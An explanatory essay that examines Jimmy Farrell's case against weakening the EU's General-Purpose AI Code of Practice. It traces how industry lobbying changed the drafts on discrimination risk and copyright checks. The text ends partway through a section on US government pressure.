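# Jimmy Farrell on industry pressure against the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and on which companies signed it

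## What is the Code of Practice, and who is Jimmy Farrell?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop AI models that can do many tasks and go into many products, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code on 10 July 2025. A company can sign and follow the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Jimmy Farrell works on EU AI policy at the think tank Pour Demain. In spring 2025, while the Code was still in draft, he argued publicly that the EU should not weaken it.

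Before joining Pour Demain, Farrell worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection committee (IMCO), one of the two committees that led the Parliament's work on the law. He has also worked in EU public affairs consultancy on digital and financial-technology policy. Such firms advise companies on how to deal with lawmakers, so he had some familiarity with the kind of lobbying that later surrounded the Code. He holds a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in public policy, both from Erasmus University Rotterdam. The OECD's profile, *Jimmy Farrell*, lists him as a civil society member of its expert group on AI incidents and as Pour Demain's EU AI Policy Lead. The online magazine Tech Policy Press, in its own page *Jimmy Farrell*, lists him as "Co-Lead".

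### The duties and the Code

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to all providers, meaning companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and place it on the EU market. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

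Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Farrell and Shamir (2024) explain in *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* that the threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training. Models above it are presumed to pose systemic risk, but a provider can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate models below it.

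These duties are broad, and "state-of-the-art" evaluation, for example, could mean many things unless someone specifies which tests to run and when. To supply that detail, Article 56 requires the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises providers, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Neither the Parliament nor the member states had included such codes in their opening positions on the law. The idea apparently comes from a proposal for lighter regulation, a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for these models and called for mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The final Act combined binding duties with a code to spell them out.

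Signing the code is voluntary. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers whether or not they sign, but non-signatories must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty. It has also said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, that non-signatories may face more requests for information, and that it may treat adherence to the code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Farrell and Shamir warned in 2024 that complying without the code could be slower and more burdensome. They cited the example of X, formerly Twitter. After X left the EU's code of practice on disinformation, the responsible commissioner pursued its compliance by other means.

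Their introduction overstates the legal effect of signing the Code by describing adherence as a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Adherence to the Code is evidence of compliance, and the Commission still weighs that evidence case by case.

Farrell and Shamir expected harmonised standards for these models in August 2027 or later, because the European process often takes up to three years and the Commission had not requested any when the Code came out. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a policy brief that thanks experts at Pour Demain, likewise treats the Code as an aid to compliance while other bodies develop the standards. Until the standards arrive, the Code is the most detailed account of compliance that the Commission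 has endorsed. Farrell and Shamir also expected it to form the basis of the standards, in which case a weak clause in the Code could carry over into them. This helps to explain why a voluntary document attracted so much lobbying.

### What the three chapters ask for

The transparency chapter centres on a Model Documentation Form, in which a provider records what the AI Office, national authorities and companies building on the model may need to know about it. Under the copyright chapter, the law firm RPC explains in *Navigating the AI Act*, signatories commit to training only on content they can lawfully access and to respecting robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell automated crawlers what not to access. They must also build technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright. The summary of training content is not part of the Code. The AI Office wrote the template for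 it in-house, and every provider must fill it in, whether or not it signed the Code.

Only providers of models with systemic risk need the third chapter, on safety and security, and the Commission says there are few such providers. The chapter sets out how they should manage those risks over time. In *EU releases General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm Baker Botts highlights continuous assessment, cooperation with external evaluators, detailed documentation, and reports of serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities. The underlying duties concern risks involving cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to the Commission's account in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Farrell cared most about this part of the Code, and in 2025 he warned about "watering down" the rules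 for these providers.

The Commission lets companies sign a single chapter of the Code. xAI, for example, signed only the third, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

### Who wrote it

Thirteen independent experts, rather than the Commission, formally drafted the Code. The AI Office appointed them as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against them, and providers' internal governance, and their work became a single chapter on safety and security. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist from Montréal, and Marietje Schaake, a fellow at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Most of the 13 came from computer science or AI governance, and most held posts outside the EU.

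The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a call for participants and a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders gave input in total, including providers, small businesses, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. Participants commented on each draft in writing and in meetings, and providers also attended workshops with the chairs.

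The chairs could adopt a rule that some or even most participants rejected, and occasionally did, whereas a European standards committee has to seek consensus. But the Code needed approval from the AI Office and the member states to have legal effect, and it would have been of little practical use unless providers were willing to sign it. The AI Office also gave the chairs legal advice throughout. Anyone who wanted a clause changed could therefore lobby several different parties.

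It is hard to reconstruct how much each of them obtained. All the chairs signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. However, Goethe University Frankfurt publishes the meetings of Alexander Peukert, the co-chair responsible for the copyright rules, in its *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*.

The first draft of the Code was 36 pages long, and the second was 66. The third consisted of four documents and contained eighteen commitments, sixteen of which applied only to models with systemic risk. This supports Farrell's remark a few weeks later that the vast majority of the rules would apply only to the largest providers, at least if one counts commitments. The final version has three documents, one for each chapter.

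### The timetable

The Act required the code to be finished by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The chairs finished it more than two months late, which left providers about three weeks to read the final text before their duties began.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the Code, missed |
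| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

On 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessments that the Code was adequate. Signatories could rely on the Code only once these assessments were published.

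For the following year, the duties applied but the Commission could not punish a breach. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For older models, the rules become enforceable in 2027, according to the technology-law society SCL in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

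Shortly before the enforcement powers began, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, finds that it neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose AI models. On that reading, the 2027 date for older models also stands, and the enforcement powers began on the original schedule, six days after the amendment took effect.

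If anything, the Omnibus gave the AI Office more to do, because the Office now has sole oversight of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). But a week after the Code was published, Prović argued in *From Code to Compliance* (2025), a brief from the think tank Interface, that the Code's success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it.

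A second code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content under Article 50 of the Act, has since appeared. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, but their signatures do not indicate support for the Code.

### What Farrell wrote, and when

Farrell has published little about the Code. His earliest piece is the introduction already mentioned, a guide for readers who wanted to follow the process. The version of 30 October 2024 is credited to him and Afek Shamir, then a fellow at Pour Demain. Farrell also wrote a version with Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The guide mostly describes what Article 56 provides for, who could take part, and who chaired which group. It also says that the contents of the Code should faithfully reflect the Act's intentions on health, safety and fundamental rights.

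Farrell (2025) makes his main argument in *Can the EU's Dual Strategy of Regulation and Investment Redefine AI Leadership?*, an op-ed published in Tech Policy Press on 8 April 2025. He contends that lighter rules for the largest providers would not help Europe catch up with the United States and China, and would deepen its dependence on American technology. Later that month, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, quoted him in a report.

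The op-ed and the quotation both predate the final Code, the op-ed by three months. The latest draft in April 2025 was the third, then four weeks old, and the op-ed does not discuss its individual measures. Farrell was defending the idea of a strong Code when the Commission had just withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and was promising simpler rules generally.

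## Why did Farrell say that weakening the Code would hurt Europe?

Farrell's argument in the April 2025 op-ed is mostly economic. He mentions that fast-improving models increase the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks, but he is addressing people who want Europe to grow faster. He argues that regulation did not cause Europe's shortage of large technology companies. He also says that weak rules for providers would leave smaller firms with the legal risk and slow AI adoption, and that nearly all the benefit of a weaker Code would go to American companies.

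### Did regulation hold Europe back?

Farrell starts with a timeline showing that the big American technology companies were founded before certain EU digital laws came into force. He argues that Europe had plenty of time to produce its own big technology companies before those laws arrived and did not, so removing the laws will not produce them now.

For the real causes he turns to *Digital Empires* (2023), a book by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia. Europe's single market is still fragmented by language, consumer taste, administrative rules and tax, which makes it hard for a start-up to expand across the bloc. Its capital markets are more fragmented still, so young companies struggle to find venture capital. Bankruptcy laws tend to favour creditors, which makes founders more cautious. Finally, the United States makes skilled migration easier. The EU's Blue Card gives access only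 to the country that issues it, while Farrell credits American schemes such as the H-1B work visa for the foreign-born chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. (Nvidia's Jensen Huang is a poor example, since he arrived as a child.)

The funding gap is large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Between 2013 and 2024, the US government committed about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants, while European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts, over 40% of which came from Britain. The gap is also old. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that nobody had built an EU company worth over €100 billion from scratch in fifty years. All six American companies worth more than €1 trillion were founded in the same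 period, according to Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy*.

Still, founding dates cannot show how much new rules burden a start-up today. The early years were also less free of rules than Farrell implies. The EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995, three years before Google was founded and nine before Facebook was. The legal scholars Anupam Chander and Tal Zarsky have argued that strict European privacy law held back internet companies while lenient American law helped them.

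Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, rejects both scholars' conclusion and gives the same four causes that Farrell takes from her book. But she concedes more than he does. She cites research finding that many apps left Google's store after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018, and that the law made data more expensive for small AI start-ups. Large American companies reportedly spent $16 million each on compliance, which small competitors could afford much less easily. She thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about AI rules. Bradford is Farrell's main authority, but her article therefore supports his account of the past better than his forecast.

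He also cites industry figures who play down regulation as an obstacle: the American venture capital firm a16z, the European firm Merantix Capital and the French provider Mistral. Three months later, Mistral joined a call to delay the AI Act, so its earlier view is now weak evidence that the rules do little harm. Mistral did not necessarily contradict itself, since a company can believe that capital matters more than regulation and still want a delay.

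The strongest economic case against the Act that I would set beside Farrell's comes from the other direction.

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, published in autumn 2025, describes an American entrepreneur building software that adapts lessons to each pupil. He would not enter the European market because the Act treats such software as high-risk and the GDPR limits the data it can collect. The essay cites Draghi's estimate that the GDPR has raised data costs for EU businesses by 20% relative to American ones. It also quotes Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act inside the Commission and now doubts whether the EU should regulate AI as a technology at all. In 2024, American companies produced 40 large foundation models, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three.

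Most of this criticism concerns the GDPR and the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed. Draghi's request for a pause also concerned the high-risk rules. The essay criticizes the rules for general-purpose models because lawmakers added them in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared and left companies with hundreds of pages of ambiguous guidance. Someone could accept nearly all of this and still want a strict Code for the largest providers, which is the only part of the system Farrell was defending.

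More recent evidence also points to privacy law. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Its paper *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. However, the Act's duties for providers had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study also measures Europe's access to American models, not whether Europeans can build their own.

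In a survey by The App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of small European technology companies said that regulation had delayed their products, and a third said they had removed or downgraded features (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). But 44% of small American companies also reported delays, even though the US has no comparable federal AI law. The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the extra burden in Europe than the 60% figure, and the survey does not separate the AI Act from other rules.

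GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, based on a study tour by American state lawmakers in December 2025, concludes that the Act is unlikely to explain Europe's lag because many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. That is a good argument about the past, but companies also respond to rules they expect. The entrepreneur with the teaching software stayed away almost a year before the high-risk rules were due. Farrell is probably right that a weaker Code would not have closed the gap with the United States. The Act may still harm Europe's economy, though, and the GDPR's record is a reason to keep checking whether it does.

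### What would weak provider rules mean for a small firm?

Farrell's second argument is that a weaker Code would hurt "downstream deployers", his term for companies that build applications on someone else's model. He expects much of Europe's AI industry to consist of such companies, and argues that checks on the model's provider give them legal certainty. Without those checks, he says, the consequences end up "falling on the shoulders of smaller players downstream".

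An imaginary company of eight people in Ghent, for example, sells schools a maths tutor built on an American provider's model. The software marks answers and chooses each pupil's next exercise. It counts as high-risk because it evaluates learning. From December 2027, the company will therefore have to manage the software's risks, keep logs, inform the schools and ensure human oversight.

Now suppose that the model often marks correct answers in Dutch as wrong. The company cannot inspect the training data, so it relies heavily on the documentation that Article 53 requires from the provider. If the provider discloses the weakness, the company can test for it, add a check or choose another model. If the provider discloses little, the company has to find the fault on its own small budget, or learn of it when a school complains. The Act does let companies that build on a model lodge complaints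 against the provider, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* explains.

The example supports Farrell, but mainly on transparency. The Ghent company needs documentation, which nearly all providers owe their customers. It benefits less directly from the chapter Farrell most wanted to protect, because that chapter covers large-scale harm, not errors such as wrongly marked homework. Liability law and the contract between the two companies, not the Code, determine who pays for a mistake. The tutor's maker keeps its own duties however careful the provider has been.

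There are also limits to what providers can do. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, an industry critique of the third draft, objects that providers often cannot see how customers use their models. An American provider is unlikely to test how well its model marks homework in Flemish schools, so the company in Ghent would have to do that under any Code. Strict enforcement also carries a risk for the company, because if the Commission restricts a model, everyone who built on it needs a replacement.

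Farrell claims more broadly that rules create trust, and that trust creates markets. He supports this with analogies to other industries. He argues that aviation, cars and medicines flourished once regulators made them safer, whereas nuclear power and crypto suffered from an initial lack of regulation, which led to Fukushima and the collapse of the exchange FTX.

Aviation fits his argument well, since American aviation companies themselves wanted federal safety rules in the 1920s because frightened passengers were bad for business. Medicines are a more mixed case. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, cite economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of stricter American drug rules as an example of how requiring proof of safety can slow innovation. The Code is much lighter than drug approval because a provider does not need the Commission's permission to release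 a model, so its benefits and drawbacks are both likely to be smaller.

Fukushima is a bad example because Japan had regulated nuclear power for decades before the 2011 accident. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, so the accident is a better argument for independent enforcement than for having rules. FTX fits somewhat better, because crypto exchanges faced lighter supervision than banks, but its founder went to prison for fraud, which was already illegal.

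None of the analogies shows that a stronger Code would lead more European businesses to use AI. Farrell points out that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, supported rules for general-purpose models. This is some evidence for his view, since Meyers and de Streel advise scepticism when large incumbents demand deregulation and smaller firms oppose it. But small firms do not all agree, as The App Association's position shows. Contrary to Farrell, Google says in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code risk slowing the development and deployment of AI in Europe. Google has an obvious interest in lighter rules, and it offers no better evidence than Farrell does.

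The GDPR is a precedent that should worry Farrell. The Commission expected it to build trust and encourage a European industry in privacy-enhancing technology, but Meyers and de Streel report that the United States now leads that industry, largely because it has more capital for risky ventures and more flexible labour law. They accept that rules can increase demand by making a technology more trustworthy, but they find very little research on whether this happens in digital markets. Their project's supporters included Amazon, Microsoft and several public regulators.

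### Would a weaker Code deepen Europe's dependence?

Farrell's third argument is that weakening the rules for models with systemic risk would "almost exclusively benefit large US incumbents", because large American companies make most of the models of this kind that Europeans use.

Critics of the Act largely agree with Farrell about who bears its burden. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) calls US companies the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU and warns that compliance costs could weaken them against China. Farrell treats the burden on US companies as a reason for Europe to resist weakening the Code. His "almost exclusively" leaves out Mistral and Chinese developers, who made about a quarter of the 58 models in Silicon Continent's count. But only three of the 58 came from the EU, so there were few European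 providers for a weaker Code to help.

It is harder to explain how this would lead to dependence. One plausible mechanism is that rules for only the largest providers give smaller European rivals some room to grow. Meyers and de Streel support such rules where a few firms have market power. But a European company that grew large enough to compete would face the same duties with far less money to meet them. Either effect is probably small compared with the gap in investment.

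The argument was more urgent because Farrell was writing during a trade war, when transatlantic relations were, in his words, at an all-time low. He mentions warnings that American technology could be used to spy on Europe and that Washington might share intelligence with Russia. The Commission had already put "Tech Sovereignty" in the title of Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. He argues that a strong Code would "return agency to the EU" by making American providers meet European standards on security, safety and ethics.

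Events in June 2026 justified his concern about dependence. The US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and switched the models off worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July, after Washington lifted the controls (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). GovAI's researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

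But no version of the Code could have kept those models running, because the EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe but cannot make a foreign government allow the sale. To be independent in that sense, Europe would need its own models and computing power, or at least several suppliers. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) raises the same problem with Austria's hope of attracting leading AI companies to the EU, writing that legal stability may appeal to them but does not replace American computing power.

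Farrell's second and third arguments are also in tension. If the Code makes American models more trustworthy, European companies will have more reason to build on them. This could help the company in Ghent and economic growth, but make Europe more dependent on those models.

Farrell wants the EU to combine regulation with investment, because he does not expect regulation to be enough on its own. He cites €317 billion that the EU and France had recently committed to AI. For the deeper problems, he refers readers to Draghi's proposals on the single market, capital markets and bankruptcy law, and to the ideas of Anna Strolenberg, a member of the European Parliament, on attracting skilled workers. On general-purpose AI, he wants the Commission to stop treating simplification as the goal and try to lead the world in setting standards.

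The hope that European rules would set world standards looks weaker now. Meyers and de Streel note that few other countries have adopted anything like the AI Act, which makes it more likely that European rules put European companies at a disadvantage. This is less of a problem for the rules Farrell was defending, because they apply to every provider that sells in the EU, including those in California.

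## How did AI companies and the US government press for changes, and what did they get?

At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published a joint report on lobbying over the Code. They quoted Farrell about companies' access to the experts drafting the Code. He said the process "could be seen as a compromise". The AI Office had included civil society, which the AI Act did not require, and had also given model providers direct access.

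Farrell's judgment is milder than that of Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which has a section headed "Potemkin participation" and concludes that big technology companies "successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code". Farrell described a trade-off, and it is not clear from the quotation whether he thought the AI Office had handled it well.

Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so they were looking for this result. They obtained confidential lobby papers from companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta, and these papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted. They also interviewed insiders, several of them anonymous, but the interviews mostly show how people who disliked the process felt about it.

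### Who had access to the chairs?

Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the providers' workshops with the chairs. The European companies on the list included Mistral and Finland's Silo AI.

About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. They attended larger meetings, submitting questions in advance through an online platform and voting on each other's questions. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

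The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity through the same channels, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with holding workshops that most participants could not attend. But the European consumer organisation BEUC, in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), praised the chairs' openness and thanked them for the civil society workshop.

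Google had the opposite complaint. In January 2025 it told the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right about the headcount, since roughly thirty companies were on the workshop list and nearly 400 organisations took part overall. But the chairs did not decide by vote, so time with them mattered more than numbers. It was also sensible to meet providers separately, because they know how they test their models and a Code they could not follow would have been useless. Farrell's word "compromise" describes this better than Google's complaint or the Commission's denial.

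The campaigners also objected to Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS, the consultants that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several providers, and CEPS had big technology companies among its paying members. The two groups complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. This work could have had a small effect on the code, but nobody has shown that the consultants changed a clause.

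### How did discrimination become an optional risk?

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five systemic risks that every provider of the most capable models would have to assess. Four were large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human oversight. The fifth was large-scale illegal discrimination, which could happen if, for example, many employers or banks used the same biased model to make decisions about people.

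Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that assessing the risk of discrimination become optional. The chairs then moved it off the mandatory list in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under that draft, a provider would have to assess the risk only if the provider could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

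The chairs said they wanted the list to focus on risks specific to such capabilities. They said some of the risks they had removed were serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and laws such as the GDPR dealt with them better.

This legal argument is reasonable, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a fairly primitive model can discriminate too. But the same definition explicitly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and other current and former members wrote to Virkkunen that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention" of the deal they had struck. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights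 group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), also argues that because many applications rely on the same few models, those models can multiply an existing problem.

This also affected the smaller companies Farrell worried about. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) warns that a provider could refuse to give European developers information about an optional risk it had chosen not to assess. The company in Ghent might then have to find out for itself whether its tutor marked some groups of pupils unfairly.

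### What happened to the copyright checks?

Corporate Europe Observatory overstates the change on copyright. It reports that a duty to conduct "copyright due diligence" on other people's datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts", but the title of that measure in the second draft already began with "Make reasonable efforts".

The third draft shortened the list of things a provider had to find out. Suppose a provider acquires a private collection of news articles from another company. Under the second draft, it would have sought assurances about the articles' copyright status and whether the supplier had lawful access to them. It would then have checked whether those assurances were plausible and, if they were inadequate, examined random samples. Under the third draft, it only had to make reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawler that collected the articles had obeyed robots.txt.

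Google and Microsoft had argued that the earlier measures would "reverse the burden of proof" in copyright law. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, makes a similar complaint and asks for due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts", wording that the draft already partly contained. Google Germany probably submitted the paper, because the timestamp on the company's register entry (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) matches the one on the record that lists the paper.

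In the third draft, the chairs weakened a measure that would have had providers make "best efforts" to stop a model from reproducing protected works it was trained on. Providers now had to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce that risk. The draft also only encouraged them to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which had previously been a commitment. The campaigners also report that a ban on using models to infringe copyright gave way to "reasonable efforts", but the draft still required providers to prohibit such uses in their terms, except for open-source models.

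The chairs responsible for copyright wrote that they had kept the core of the earlier drafts "in a simplified and clearer form". That explains why the text got shorter, but not why a provider should no longer ask whether its supplier had lawful access to the material.

### Did lobbying cause these changes?

Industry pressure probably changed the Code to some extent, but the sequence of events cannot prove it. Two of the most affected companies asked for a specific change on discrimination, and the chairs made it in the next draft. Corporate Europe Observatory takes identical wording from Google and Microsoft as proof that they coordinated. They may have, but a trade association could also have given both the same text.

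However, the chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft, and the companies were surely not alone in wanting a shorter list of risks. The AI Office had already noted in that draft that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead. Meyer notes that the second draft had also already dropped large-scale disinformation, which the first had named as a systemic risk. Since the chairs cannot discuss the details until 2030, outsiders are unlikely to learn which arguments persuaded them.

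Companies also failed to get some of the changes they wanted. The unsigned paper in the lobby register objected to compulsory risk assessments by outsiders, but the chairs kept them in the third draft, with exceptions and a grace period until November 2025. The chairs also required providers to keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12. But they dropped the numerical performance indicators that the paper had criticised, explaining that some were easy to game.

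The clearest hint about motive comes from Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, in which a critic of the draft recalls an unnamed participant in a private discussion saying that requirements needed to be reduced so that Europe would not miss out on AI. This fits the campaigners' account, but one second-hand, anonymous remark is weak evidence.

### Did the drafts go beyond the AI Act?

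The companies' main objection was that the chairs were inventing duties lawmakers had not agreed to. This objection deserves to be taken seriously, partly because independent lawyers also made it.

Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, argued in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), published on the same day as Farrell's op-ed, that the third draft of the Code went beyond the AI Act. One of the Act's recitals lets providers test their most capable models either internally or externally, but the draft required an independent external assessment before release unless an exception applied. Ebers also found no basis in the Act for making providers ask how someone else's crawler had behaved. The Commission can give the Code general validity through an implementing act, which may not amend or supplement the underlying law. Ebers therefore thought the Commission would have exceeded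 its powers by approving the draft unchanged.

Although the Code is voluntary, Ebers argues that it will shape how the Commission enforces the Act for everybody, which is plausible given the advantages promised to signatories. But his argument proves less than he suggests, because a duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is so broad that almost any useful detail will look like an addition. Benifei and his colleagues also accused the chairs of departing from the Act, but by demanding too little. Both complaints could be right, since they concern different clauses.

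*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper, raised some reasonable practical objections. It warned that there were few qualified external assessors, and it objected to a report that providers would owe the AI Office within four weeks of notifying it about a model, often before training had finished. The paper went to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025, and timestamps in the Lobbyregister (2025) suggest that it came from Microsoft Germany. It also called for external assessment to be voluntary and for harmful manipulation to be listed with discrimination as an optional risk.

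Providers did not all want the same things. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was on the list for the provider workshops, complained in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft hurt smaller players by reducing transparency.

### Was the final Code weaker than the third draft?

The final text was weaker in some places, but in others the chairs restored what they had taken out. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, when they work out which systemic risks a model poses. However, discrimination did not return to the list of risks that every provider must assess in full. Harmful manipulation stayed on that list, despite the paper that probably came from Microsoft.

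| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory risk | Optional unless foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities | Providers must consider it, but it is not on the mandatory list |
| Datasets from third parties | Seek assurances, check them, sample the data if needed | Ask whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No specific measure |
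| Outputs that copy protected works | Best efforts to prevent them | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards to prevent them |
| External assessment before release | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |

The companies therefore did best on third-party datasets, where the check was removed entirely. The members of Parliament regained some of what they had lost on discrimination. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, had responded warmly to their letter in March, and Benifei left a meeting with the AI Office expecting improvements. The members were lobbying too, and the evidence for their influence is likewise that the chairs changed the text after they asked.

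Industry thought the final version was an improvement. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed its flexibility and better fit with the Act's scope, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found it simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but still too bureaucratic and vague. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* quotes Google as saying that the text "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals.

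Benifei and his fellow member of Parliament Michael McNamara welcomed the Code as a compromise and a first level of protection, but they worried about how the Commission would implement it (Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*). Their reaction suggests that companies did not simply get their way.

The last weeks of drafting are the least clear. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They argued that officials had come to measure success by whether big companies signed, which let those companies gain leverage by threatening not to sign. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until that year, so he may have been well informed, but the article offers no documents to support the claim about access.

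### What did the US government do?

The US government began by criticising European technology rules in general. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "tightening the screws" on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake". At the same summit, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week earlier.

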